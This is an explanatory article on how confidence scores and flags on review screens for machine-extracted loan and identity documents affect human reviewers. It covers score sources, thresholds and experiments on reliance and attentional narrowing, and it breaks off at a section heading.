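# Showing confidence scores to reviewers of machine-extracted data, and the errors they miss in unflagged fields

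## Confidence scores on a data review screen

Banks, lenders and identity-check firms use software to read values out of payslips, bank statements, tax forms and passports. The software makes mistakes, so people check its output on a review screen, which usually has the extracted values on one side and an image of the document on the other. Many of these screens also use a confidence score, a number the system gives each value to indicate how likely it is to be right. Some screens display the number, while others colour the doubtful values or move the cursor to them.

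Confidence scores are meant to save labour by showing reviewers where the errors probably are. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, a paper from the Singapore bank OCBC, write that checking extracted fields by hand is still the main cost per document in most financial institutions. But marking some values also implies that the unmarked ones are probably correct, and reviewers may check those less closely than they would on a screen with no marks. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests this by varying the display in loan or identity-check review. The nearest evidence comes from studies of people correcting speech transcripts, proofreading, editing machine translations, reading medical images and weighing advice from AI systems.

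### One loan file

Suppose a borrower sends in a payslip and a bank statement. The extraction system has a fixed list of fields to fill, each for one item of data from a document. The payslip fields might be the employer, employee's name, pay date, gross pay, deductions and net pay. The bank statement fields might be the account holder, account number, salary credit and closing balance. A reviewer compares each value with the page, then confirms it, corrects it or passes the file to a colleague.

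The software may misread a character, so that 4,250 becomes 4,260. It may also read every character correctly but pick the wrong figure, such as year-to-date gross pay when the lender wants monthly gross pay. It may also lose a number's sign. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026), a theoretical paper without data, gives the example of a payroll payment that appears in parentheses in a statement's debit column but that a system returns as a positive amount.

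Many of these wrong values look normal. In *Who Fails Where?*, Li, Deslandes and colleagues (2026) had language models and a research assistant fill 185 fields from each of 49 ultrasound reports. The best model got 86.0% of the fields right and the assistant 98.4%. On text and category fields, the model tended to produce correctly formatted entries with the wrong meaning, which no format check can catch. The assistant mostly made data-entry errors, such as failing to split a three-part measurement across three fields. Li and colleagues conclude that the screen should link every value to the text it came from. Payslips need the same link, because a gross pay of 51,000 looks plausible until the reviewer sees which column it sits in.

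According to Lonkar, the reviewer may then correct a machine error, accept it, needlessly change a correct value, or escalate a case that can't be settled from the page. The most important figure for a lender is the detection rate, the share of wrong values that a reviewer finds, and a lender can't know it just from having a human checkpoint.

Rules can catch some errors without confidence scores. Net pay should equal gross pay minus deductions plus any additions, and the same amount should appear as a credit on the bank statement. UiPath, an automation company, tells customers in *Training high performing models* to build as many such rules as they can and to use confidence only as a last resort. But these rules can miss errors. If the system takes gross pay, deductions and net pay all from the year-to-date column, the subtraction still works. Fields such as the pay date aren't part of any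 calculation, so the score may be the only warning a reviewer gets.

### Where a field's score comes from

The oldest source of confidence scores is optical character recognition (OCR), the software that turns an image of text into text. IBM's *Confidence levels*, a help page for its Datacap product, describes a score from 1 to 10 for every character. In the page's sample date, the first two characters score 7 and 4, and the rest score 10. A value has many characters or words, so a product also needs a rule for combining their scores. Instabase's extraction software uses the lowest score, according to the company's *Validating documents*. If "Amy" scores 95% and "Cooper" 65%, the account-holder field gets an OCR score of 65%.

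Instabase uses the same name to explain that a high OCR score for Amy Cooper means the letters are probably right, but not that Amy Cooper holds the account. Such a score also misses the year-to-date mistake, because every digit of the wrong figure was read correctly. Microsoft's *Interpret and improve accuracy and confidence scores* advises users to look at both the word score, which covers transcription, and the field score, which covers the position of the value on the page. Since a November 2024 version, the field score for custom models has included the word scores.

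Language models offer a different source of confidence scores. They write in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and compute a probability for every candidate token at each step. Say a model writes a net pay of 3,187.40 as four tokens with probabilities 0.99, 0.98, 0.60 and 0.99. Multiplying these gives the field a score of 0.58. Averaging them on a logarithmic scale, a common choice, gives 0.87, and taking the lowest gives 0.60. A screen that flags scores below 0.80 would flag this field if it used the product or the lowest probability, but not if it used the average.

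These probabilities measure how likely the model was to produce its text, not whether that text matches the document. Kumar (2026) points out in *Beyond Logprobs* that a model can transcribe garbled OCR output with high probability at every token. In *VERDICT*, Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which the probability of a sequence was as closely related to its length and the frequency of its words as to its correctness. Many model providers also do not release token probabilities. Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, give Anthropic's models and some reasoning models from OpenAI and Google as examples.

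A developer without access to the probabilities can ask the model how confident it is. Jin and colleagues asked for the exact printed text of each field on the page and a confidence score, given as a whole number from 0 to 100. This works with any model and costs almost nothing, but the scores tend to bunch near the top of the scale.

The last common method is to run the extraction several times and count how often the answers agree. Five runs cost five times as much as one and, as Kumar notes, can produce only six different scores. This method also detects only errors that vary from run to run. If the model picks the year-to-date figure every time, the wrong value gets a perfect score. Jin and colleagues found that many extraction errors repeat like this.

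Researchers usually use the AUROC to measure how well these sources separate right values from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right value scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores get 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1. On 267 invoice fields, Kumar measured 0.71 for averaged token probabilities, 0.69 for stated confidence and 0.74 for agreement over five runs. Jin and colleagues tested two models on three sets of business documents, and stated confidence and agreement both scored between 0.54 and 0.74. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, measured a much higher 0.845 for the stated confidence of Claude Sonnet 5 on 800 receipts. A score's quality depends heavily on the model and the documents as well as the method, so a lender has to measure it on its own files.

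Newer research systems do better by using evidence from outside the model's own answer. Kumar combines token probabilities with OCR scores, image sharpness and the agreement between two differently organised readings of the same page, and reaches 0.93. Jin and colleagues add a check that the value is where that field normally appears on similar pages and a comparison with a second model, and reach 0.91 or more on all three document sets. Goh and Mueller have another language model check the answer. In their worked example, the system extracts four fields from a one-line payment notice. The vendor scores 0.99 and the currency 0.98. The date, extracted as 31 February, scores 0.03, and a total that is fifty cents too high scores 0.16.

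Harikrishnan and colleagues compute two scores for each field, one for the value and one for the place on the page that supposedly supports it, because either can be wrong while the other is right. They also observe that most extraction systems in use today have neither confidence scores nor source locations built in. A review screen that does show a score may well use one of the simple scores.

### From a score to a flag

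A review product compares each field's confidence score with a threshold. It flags every field that scores below the threshold with a visible mark and leaves the rest unflagged.

Vendors and customers set very different thresholds. Datacap's default is strict, turning a whole field yellow if even one character scores below 10. Instabase lets a customer set one threshold for a project and another for a particular field, and applies the stricter of the two. UiPath warns that thresholds do not carry over between models. Some models almost always return scores between 0.9 and 1, so a threshold of 0.85 would flag almost nothing with them. After a major change to a model's architecture, the customer has to choose the threshold again.

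A coarse score makes it harder to choose a threshold, because no threshold can separate fields with the same score. Gurram found this out by accident when a processing step failed to run, which removed one of the five inputs to a combined score. The number of distinct scores dropped from 1,702 to 257. One group of 221 fields now shared a single score near the top, so a threshold could only accept all of them or none.

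Lonkar works out where the line should go in principle. Let *q* be the probability that a value is right, *L* the loss if a wrong value gets through, *c* the cost of a check, and *r* the probability that the field is still wrong after the check. Accepting the value unseen costs (1 − *q*)*L* on average. Checking it costs *c* + *rL*. The check is therefore worth making when

*q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*.

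The right threshold depends on how much an error in the field would cost. If a check costs $0.50 and leaves 1% of fields wrong, the threshold should be about 0.99 for a monthly income, where an error costs the lender $200, and 0.89 for the second line of an address, where an error costs $5. This calculation assumes that the scores are calibrated, meaning that fields scored 0.89 are correct 89% of the time. Lonkar also treats *r* as a given, but in practice it depends on how carefully people check, which the display itself may change.

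Wherever the threshold is set, each field falls into one of four groups. An account number with a smudged digit may be flagged and wrong, so the reviewer has a chance to correct it. A faint pay date that the software read correctly may be flagged and right, and takes the reviewer a few seconds to check. Most fields are unflagged and right. The year-to-date gross pay with a score of 0.97 is unflagged and wrong. It is a confidently wrong value, meaning an error with a score high enough to avoid a flag. UiPath tells its customers to expect many correct values with low scores and "relatively rare" incorrect ones with scores over 0.9.

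### What review products do with the score

Some review screens show the confidence score as a number and leave the judgement to the reviewer. The screen in UiPath's *Compact Validation Station* shows a percentage for every field, and hovering over a circle beside the value shows the OCR and extraction scores separately. A small crop of the document appears next to the value for comparison. UiPath says the score is for guidance only. ABBYY Vantage shows a score beside each recognised character in a doubtful field.

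Highlighting depends on a confidence threshold that someone has set in advance. Datacap's two review programs colour a field yellow if it contains any low-confidence character. Inside the field, the web version shows the doubtful characters in red, while the desktop version highlights them on the image of the document. ABBYY uses red both for doubtful characters and for values that break a rule, and adds other signs to distinguish them. UiPath has four bands: red below 50%, yellow from 50% to 85%, light green from 86% to 99%, and green at 100%. Validating a value by hand raises its score, so green at 100% can mean either that a person approved the value or that the machine was certain of it.

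A product can also use the score to order the work. Thomson Reuters' *Reviewing data in Verification* describes a tax-preparation tool in which the cursor starts on the first uncertain field and the Enter key moves it to the next uncertain one, until none remain. Uncertain fields are yellow and certain ones are green. The instructions are slightly inconsistent about the green fields. The colour key lists them as requiring verification, but a later line says only that users "can also" verify them, and the Enter key skips them. Box's developer guide suggests ordering the whole review queue by score, with the lowest-scoring extractions first.

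The remaining use is routing, where the score determines which values a person reviews. Microsoft describes either accepting a value automatically or sending it to a human, and Instabase and Box let customers send only the low-scoring fields to review. Routing does not require anyone to see a score, so a lender could route values by score and then hide the scores from reviewers. Whether that is better than showing them depends on how seeing the scores affects reviewers' checking.

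Real products mix these uses. ABBYY collapses any table that contains no low-confidence characters and no rule errors. UiPath lets reviewers save time by filtering the list down to low-confidence values. In both cases, as with the Enter key in the tax tool, reviewers can still look at the other values, but the effect can be close to routing if they don't. A lender that routes has decided to accept some values without a human check and can estimate the errors that will get through. When a reviewer skips from flag to flag, nobody has decided to accept the unchecked values, and the lender may believe that a person checked the whole file.

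### A running example

A hypothetical lender illustrates the trade-off. It processes 1,000 loan files with 20 fields each, or 20,000 fields in all. The system gets 400 fields wrong and flags 1,200 fields.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 240 | 960 | 1,200 |
| Unflagged | 160 | 18,640 | 18,800 |
| Total | 400 | 19,600 | 20,000 |

Flag recall, the share of all wrong values that are flagged, is 240 out of 400, or 60%. Flag precision, the share of flagged values that are wrong, is 240 out of 1,200, or 20%. Of the 18,800 unflagged fields, 160 contain wrong values, or about one in 118.

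These flags are useful because a flagged field is more than twenty times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one. A reviewer who checked only the flagged fields would do 6% of the comparisons and could find up to 60% of the errors, but would miss all 160 wrong values that had high confidence scores. A reviewer who also checks the unflagged fields will typically see more than a hundred correct values there for each wrong one, which is dull work and gives little reason to expect an error in the next field.

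An error rate of 2% per field is optimistic but not absurd. Goh and Mueller tested two leading models of 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on extracting personal information from text, and both got 97.9% of fields right. On insurance claims, they got 76.7% and 77.5% right. Even small error rates per field add up over a document. In the personal-information test, GPT-5 got every field right in only 46% of documents. If errors fell at random, about a third of the invented loan files would contain at least one wrong value, and about 15% would contain a wrong value with a high confidence score. Real errors cluster in difficult documents, as Gurram found with receipts and forms, so fewer files would probably be affected, but each would contain more errors.

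The lender in this example would not have the table, but it could estimate flag precision from reviewers' corrections to flagged fields. To estimate flag recall, it would need a careful second check of a random sample of unflagged values to find out how many are wrong. Jin and colleagues mention that financial institutions already have to sample-check processed items, including those that no person reviewed the first time. The samples need to be large, because 500 unflagged fields would contain about four wrong values, too few to distinguish an error rate of one in 118 from a rate half or twice as high.

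## How a displayed score changes acceptance of a single value

Most experiments on confidence scores use a much simpler task than reviewing a loan file. A person sees one answer from an AI system, with or without a score, and decides whether to accept or override it. The person has no other fields to check, so any change in behaviour comes from the score itself. People in these experiments often accept more answers when the scores are high and fewer when they are low, but they seldom get more answers right.

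### Accepting too much and accepting too little

Researchers call the goal appropriate reliance. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) defines it as accepting the AI's advice when it is likely to be correct and rejecting it otherwise. A person who accepts a wrong answer has over-relied, and a person who rejects a right one has under-relied. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, turn the two failures into rates:

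over-reliance = wrong final decisions after wrong advice ÷ all wrong advice

under-reliance = wrong final decisions after right advice ÷ all right advice

For a lender, over-reliance is approximately 100% minus the detection rate. If the software gets 400 fields wrong and the reviewer corrects 300 of them, over-reliance is 25%. The two rates can add up to slightly more or less than 100%, because a reviewer may spot an error and then type in a wrong correction. A display that makes reviewers more suspicious tends to lower over-reliance and raise under-reliance, so a study needs to report both.

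Many studies use measures that don't require knowing the right answer. Agreement is the share of cases in which the person's final answer matches the AI's, including cases where the person would have given that answer anyway. The switch rate, a stricter measure, is how often people adopt the AI's answer after first giving a different one. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AIs at once, also measures how often the final answer is right when the person's first answer differed from the AI's.

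The hypothetical lender would learn very little from the agreement rate. Its software gets 98% of fields right, so a perfect reviewer would agree with it 98% of the time, and a reviewer who accepted everything without looking would agree 100%. The switch rate doesn't suit a review screen either, because it requires people to answer before they see the machine's answer, and the screen already shows the extracted value.

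Ma and colleagues also point out that studies judge whether reliance is appropriate in two ways. Some measure whether people rely on the AI more when its confidence is higher and less when it is lower, while others measure whether the resulting decisions are correct. A display can do well on the first measure and fail on the second.

### The income-prediction experiment

Later work on displayed scores most often starts from an experiment in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020). The researchers recruited 72 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read profiles from 1994 census data and predicted whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. A profile listed eight attributes, such as age, occupation and marital status, and showed how many in ten people with each attribute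 earned more than $50,000. A model trained on the same data made its own predictions. The researchers wanted a task on which neither people nor the model would be much more accurate, and they roughly got one, with participants alone right 65% of the time and the model 75%.

Participants practised on 20 profiles and then did 40 for money, gaining 5 cents for a right answer and losing 2 cents for a wrong one. For each profile, they first made their own prediction, then saw some information from the model and chose between their prediction and the model's. Afterwards they learned whether each prediction was right.

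The design had three factors, which made eight conditions with nine people in each:

- Half the participants saw a confidence score, worded as the number of times out of ten that the model was correct on similar people.
- Half saw the model's prediction, while the others had to decide whether to hand over the decision without seeing it.
- Half worked with a model that lacked marital status, the most useful attribute, and knew that they had this extra information.

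The scores closely matched the model's real accuracy, whereas other experiments distort scores on purpose. The researchers picked equal numbers of profiles from five bands of confidence between 50% and 100%, so every participant saw many uncertain predictions.

Participants who saw confidence scores adopted clearly more of the model's predictions above 80% confidence than participants who saw no scores. Between 60% and 80% the scores made little difference, and below 60% participants who saw them seemed to trust the model slightly less. Participants who saw no scores adopted predictions about equally often at every level of confidence. The pattern was the same when participants had to decide whether to use the model's prediction without seeing it.

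Final accuracy didn't improve. The researchers had expected people to correct the model's mistakes when it was uncertain, but on those predictions person and model together did no better than the model alone. Knowing about marital status didn't help either, perhaps because the model was nearly as accurate without it (83% on test data, against 84% with it).

Zhang and colleagues showed nine more people a chart of how much each attribute had contributed to the prediction, instead of a score. These participants adopted predictions at much the same rate whatever the model's confidence, although a chart with no strong bars might have suggested that confidence was low. The group was very small, but if the result holds, people need to see the uncertainty stated explicitly.

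The main comparison had 36 people in each group, so it could have missed a small gain in accuracy. Ma and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the same kind of income data, with 50 people who saw scores and 44 who didn't. Each person judged 20 profiles. The model was right on six of the ten profiles with low scores, which averaged 0.6, and on nine of the ten with high scores, which averaged 0.9. Again, accuracy did not differ between the groups. People who saw scores followed the model less often when it was wrong, but also less often when it was right. The scores seem to have made them warier of the model without making them better at choosing when to overrule it.

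### Why accuracy can stay flat

People can use a score to decide which answers to doubt, but they still have to find better ones. Participants in the income experiment couldn't, because the profiles that were hard for the model were also hard for them, and they were less accurate than the model at every confidence level. On high-confidence profiles, they already agreed with the model most of the time, so trusting it more changed few of their answers.

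Suppose an AI gives 100 answers. 80 have high scores, and 76 of those are right. The other 20 have low scores, and 12 of those are right. A person who follows the scores perfectly accepts all 80 high-scoring answers and uses their own judgement on the other 20.

| Who decides the 20 low-scoring answers | Right among the 80 | Right among the 20 | Total right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The AI | 76 | 12 | 88 |
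| A person with the same information as the AI, right 55% of the time | 76 | 11 | 87 |
| A person who can look up the answer, right 95% of the time | 76 | 19 | 95 |

The gain is the number of low-scoring answers multiplied by the difference between the person's accuracy on them and the AI's. It is 20 × (0.55 − 0.60), or −1, for the first person and 20 × (0.95 − 0.60), or +7, for the second. Both people rely on the AI in the same way, so a behaviour-based measure can't distinguish them. The four high-scoring wrong answers remain in every row because a person who follows the scores never questions those answers.

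Reviewers can improve on the AI's results by overriding only a few of the uncertain values, as long as they pick the right ones. They don't have to be more accurate than the AI on all of them. A new reviewer who knows little about payslips in general might recognise one employer's layout, correct three of 20 uncertain values and leave the other 17 alone. The improvement depends on the reviewer knowing something useful that the AI doesn't, in the places where the AI is weak.

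Zhang and colleagues describe this in terms of error boundaries, the limits beyond which a person or a model is likely to go wrong. They suspected that their participants and their model had mostly the same boundaries, and left later work to test whether scores help more when the boundaries differ. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues that gives some support for this idea. The meta-analysis found that working with an AI tended to help on tasks where people were already better than the AI, and to do harm where the AI was better.

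### Scores against a track record

A much larger experiment found that scores barely affected what people accepted. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022), 1,224 people predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. As in the income experiment, participants gave their own prediction, saw the model's, and then gave a final one. Some participants saw only confidence scores between 0.5 and 0.8, and the rest saw only scores between 0.8 and 1.

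The researchers also varied two figures for the model's overall accuracy. They told some participants that it had been right on 60% of earlier cases and others that it had been right on 90%. After 20 of the 40 tasks, they revealed its accuracy so far, which was 55% or 95% depending on the group. All groups saw the same predictions in the last 20 tasks.

High scores raised people's belief in the predictions. Among participants whose model would turn out to be 55% accurate, those shown high scores rated the predictions 7.2 percentage points more likely to be right than those shown the same predictions with low scores. But they were hardly more willing to follow them. The effect on switching was 0.15 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from just below zero to 0.31. Once participants had learned the model's results on the first 20 tasks, the scores had no detectable effect on switching or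 agreement. The results themselves had a large effect on switching, at 0.75 standard deviations, and the accuracy on earlier cases had a small one, at 0.19.

Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as an estimate. They also suspect that part of the effect on belief came from participants using the score they had just seen as a starting point when they stated their own belief on the same scale from 0 to 1.

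The conflict with Zhang and colleagues may come mostly from the design. Participants in the income experiment saw the whole range of scores and got feedback after every profile, so they could learn that high scores usually went with right answers. Each person in the dating experiment saw only high scores or only low ones, so they had little reason to treat one prediction differently from the next. The dating experiment also had no group without scores, so it can't show the effect of adding them.

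Both situations exist in document review. Reviewers whose software scores almost everything above 0.9, as some of UiPath's models do, are closer to the participants in the dating experiment. They might judge the software by the vendor's accuracy figure or by how it did on the last few files. Recent experience is a poor guide when errors are rare. If 2% of fields are wrong and the errors fall at random, more than a third of runs of 50 fields contain no errors.

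### Uncertainty in words

Language models can also express uncertainty in words. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions with or without responses from a fictional AI search engine. When a response opened with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", participants had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often. They also answered more questions correctly, mainly because they accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. An impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

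This is one of the few results where showing uncertainty improved decisions. It fits the argument about knowledge if participants could answer some of the questions themselves once they stopped deferring to the search engine.

In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it came with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time when it came with "I am certain it's". Differences in the middle of the range are harder to interpret. People relied on the answer 68% of the time with "I would answer it's" and only 52% of the time with "I'm pretty sure it's". The published rates are all multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses for each phrase. That would make the gap roughly four responses.

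If a system displays neither a score nor a phrase of this kind, people have to judge its confidence from the way the answer reads. For *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers and explanations from three models that are now old, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations reached only 0.59 to 0.60. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right from wrong.

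The researchers then had the models write explanations that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure. Afterwards they selected the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. For these responses, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

On the multiple-choice questions, participants also had to give their own answer. The better wording helped them tell which of the model's answers were doubtful, but it didn't make their own answers more accurate. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time. That six-point difference on 18% of the answers lowers overall accuracy by about one point, which is close to the one- or two-point gap between the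 participants and the models.

### Newer results

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared showing people only the AI's answer with also showing them its probability for every option. They used two tasks, with 20 people in each group. Everyone did ten problems, chosen so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four.

The first task was a set of visual puzzles in which people pick the missing panel of a pattern. People without help got 24.6% right. The groups with AI help, which differed in what they saw besides the answer, got between 53.5% and 60.5%. The group shown probabilities scored highest, but the differences between the groups with help could easily be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, the group shown probabilities rejected its answer and found the right one 37.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% for a group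 that read explanations by a language model. That difference may be real, but the overall test across the groups just missed significance.

The second task used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and its results show the trade-off more clearly.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
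| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw probabilities corrected more of the wrong answers but accepted fewer of the right ones, by 7.5 percentage points in each case. Because 60% of the answers were right, they lost 4.5 points of accuracy on the right answers and gained only 3 on the wrong ones. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had accepted every answer, which would have scored 60%. Groups of 20 are too small for these differences to be strong evidence, but Ma and colleagues found the same shift from over-reliance to under-reliance.

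Only the people shown explanations outperformed the AI, perhaps because they could compare the reasoning with the text of the question. A probability doesn't help with that comparison. Explanations didn't have this advantage on the visual puzzles, where the people shown them had the lowest rate of corrections.

Loconte and colleagues found that people moved further from an AI's judgement the more confident it was, which is the opposite of the usual result. Their 373 participants read statements about events such as car accidents and judged whether each was true or a lie. A fictitious AI gave its judgement on a slider from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), and participants answered on their own slider, which started at zero. The researchers told half of them that the AI was 54% accurate and the other half that it was 89% accurate.

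Part of this result may come from the slider. A cautious person who puts every true-looking statement at +20 is 5 points from an AI judgement of +25 and 25 points from one of +45, but agrees with both. The slider can't explain the whole result, because when the researchers measured distance regardless of direction, it grew with confidence only for judgements of lying. The participants with the better AI also had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.90 for the AI alone, so they must have reversed many of its correct judgements.

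Loconte and colleagues think that people are reluctant to call someone a liar based on a machine's output, and that people overrate their own ability to spot lies. Neither tendency applies much to a misread pay date. But an identity-check reviewer who sees a passport flagged as probably forged, with a score of 97%, might well react like the study's participants.

People's confidence in their own judgement also affects whether they accept AI advice in the other tasks. In a smaller experiment with the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues asked 27 people how sure they were before revealing the AI's answer. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting an AI answer that conflicted with their own. Ma and colleagues found that people with poorly calibrated self-confidence accepted more wrong advice and rejected more right advice. Two reviewers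 can therefore respond differently to the same score on the same value.

### When the reviewer has the document

Most of these participants had no way to find out the right answer, whereas a reviewer can look at the payslip. The research assistant in the ultrasound study by Li and colleagues got far more fields right than the best model, so a person with the document can have a good deal of information that the software lacks. A low score that makes a reviewer look at the page should therefore improve accuracy, even though low scores didn't do so in the income experiment.

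Doubting a right value also does much less harm when the reviewer has the document. On the LSAT questions, people who rejected a right answer ended up with a wrong one, whereas a reviewer who doubts a right value usually spends a few seconds checking the page and then confirms it. Suppose scores affected the hypothetical lender's reviewers as much as the probabilities affected the LSAT group. The reviewers would doubt an additional 7.5% of the 19,600 right values and of the 400 wrong ones, which means 1,470 unnecessary checks and 30 extra errors found. At $0.50 a check, each extra error would cost $25 to find, which is worth paying for a monthly income but not for the second line of an address.

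The reviewer has this advantage only after looking at the document. In the income and dating experiments, participants had to study each case and commit to an answer before they saw a score. On a review screen, the value and its score appear together from the start, and a reviewer can accept a value scored 0.97 without looking at the document. High scores could therefore do more harm on a review screen than they did in the income experiment.

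Easy checking is therefore important. *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased participants' reliance on both right and wrong answers, but sources reduced their reliance on wrong ones. A review screen can provide the source by showing a crop of the payslip next to the value, as UiPath does. The reviewer then sees the evidence whatever the score, and if the crop includes the column heading, they can see that a value scored 0.97 is a year-to-date figure.

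## Why reviewers look less at what is not flagged

Every reviewer of a loan file has to choose where to look, but the experiments on single answers leave out that choice. Flags influence it and may cause attentional narrowing, in which reviewers check unmarked items less carefully because other items are marked.

### Narrowing, over-trust and anchoring

Suppose the software enters year-to-date gross pay of 51,000 as monthly gross pay, gives it a confidence score of 0.97, and flags only the pay date. Three reviewers accept the wrong figure. The first trusts the software in general and would have skimmed the file even without the scores and flags. The second anchors on the prefilled value, finds 51,000 on the payslip, and moves on without checking which column it is in. The third would normally have checked gross pay, but checked only the flagged pay date before going to the next file.

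Removing the flags would help only the reviewer who went straight to the flagged pay date. The reviewer who anchored on the extracted value might do better if the screen hid that value until they had typed in their own reading. The reviewer who trusted the software needs evidence that it makes mistakes. A lender that later finds the wrong income in its records can't tell which of these three reasons led the reviewer to miss it.

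An experiment can isolate narrowing by showing the same wrong, unflagged value on two screens that differ only in whether other fields are flagged. General trust and anchoring should affect both screens equally, so any difference in the detection rate comes from the flags. Many studies compare flagged and unflagged errors on the same screen, which exaggerates the harm because the difference includes both the help reviewers get from flags and any drop in how often they catch unflagged errors.

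*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of earlier research, attributes much of this behaviour to how people divide their attention. Complacency, or monitoring an automatic system too little, appears mainly when other tasks compete for attention, and it affects experts as well as beginners. On this account, reviewers can stop checking the software without having an exaggerated belief in it, because they have other things to do and see no harm when they skip a check.

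### Compliance and reliance

Research on alarms distinguishes compliance, which is acting on a warning, from reliance, which is taking no precautions because there is no warning. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) suggested the distinction, and Meyer (2004) developed it in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. A reviewer who checks a pay date because it is flagged in yellow is complying, and one who skips gross pay because it isn't flagged is relying.

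In principle, compliance should depend on how often flags are right, and reliance on how often unflagged values are right. For the hypothetical lender, these figures are 20% (the flag precision) and 99.15%. If reviewers judged the two separately, extra false flags would make them slower to act on flags but wouldn't change how they treated unflagged fields.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether people treat compliance and reliance separately. Its 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target under control while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge went out of its safe range in half of the 80 trials, and the students had to press a key when it did. One group had no alarm, and a second had a perfect one. A third had an alarm that caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without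 one. The fourth had an alarm that never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of mistake to expect.

The alarm's misses affected only reliance. Students whose alarm missed failures watched the gauge more and controlled the joystick less well than students with the perfect alarm. They caught 95% of the failures that the alarm missed. When the alarm sounded, they responded in about 0.4 seconds, as fast as the students with the perfect alarm.

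False alarms affected what students did both when the alarm sounded and when it was silent. Students with the false-alarm system took 1.7 seconds to respond to a real alarm, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They also controlled the joystick worse while the alarm was silent, although silence always meant that the gauge was safe. They were worse at telling failures from normal readings than the students with no alarm. An earlier eye-tracking study, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), had results in the same direction but was too small to be conclusive.

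The exact figures are uncertain because each group had only eight students, and the error rates were extreme. Still, the result suggests that a lender can't judge its false flags only by the time they waste. False flags might also make reviewers distrust the software as a whole and check more unflagged fields, as the students did with the gauge. That isn't a reason to add false flags, because the students also did worse overall.

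Dixon and colleagues think false alarms have wider effects partly because people notice them more easily than misses. In their experiment, the screen flashed red or green after every trial, so students found out about failures that both they and the alarm had missed. Loan reviewers rarely get this feedback. They see every false flag as soon as they check it, but a wrong value they skip goes into the approved file unnoticed. They can therefore learn from experience to distrust the flags but not the unflagged fields.

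### How flags could let more errors through

The worry about flags is an argument with four steps:

1. Flags change where reviewers expect errors.
2. Reviewers don't have time to check every field carefully.
3. They therefore check flagged fields more and unflagged fields less.
4. More wrong values get through in the unflagged fields than would have without flags.

People seem to adjust their expectations to the quality of the marks. In *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew, 2024), people stopped searching too soon when the marks usually pointed to the target, but not when the marks were often wrong. The students whose alarm missed failures also knew that silence was weak evidence that nothing had failed. Of their 72 silent trials, 32 contained a failure, so they kept watching.

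Lack of time explains less than one might expect. Suppose the lender's reviewers have time to check 10,000 of the 20,000 fields carefully, and a careful check always finds an error. Without flags, they choose fields at random. With flags, they can check all 1,200 flagged fields first and then either use the remaining 8,800 checks on unflagged fields or stop.

| How reviewers work | Errors found in fields the software would flag | Errors found in the other fields | Total found |
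|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No flags, half of all fields | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Flagged fields first, then others until time runs out | 240 | 75 | 315 |
| Flagged fields only | 240 | 0 | 240 |
| No flags, 80% of all fields | 192 | 128 | 320 |

When reviewers shift checks to the flagged fields, they miss only five more errors elsewhere, because so few fields have flags. They miss many more when they finish the flagged fields and stop, even though they have time left. A lender should therefore worry most about reviewers stopping after the last flag, which is easy to do on a screen where the Enter key jumps from one uncertain field to the next.

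The table also shows why narrowing doesn't always make the review worse overall. Reviewers who check only flagged fields do better than reviewers who would find half of the errors without flags, but worse than those who would find 80%. A lender can't tell whether flags help or harm unless it knows what share of errors its reviewers find without them. Few lenders are likely to know this, because they would have to plant known errors or carefully recheck finished files.

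### Is it sensible to skip unflagged fields?

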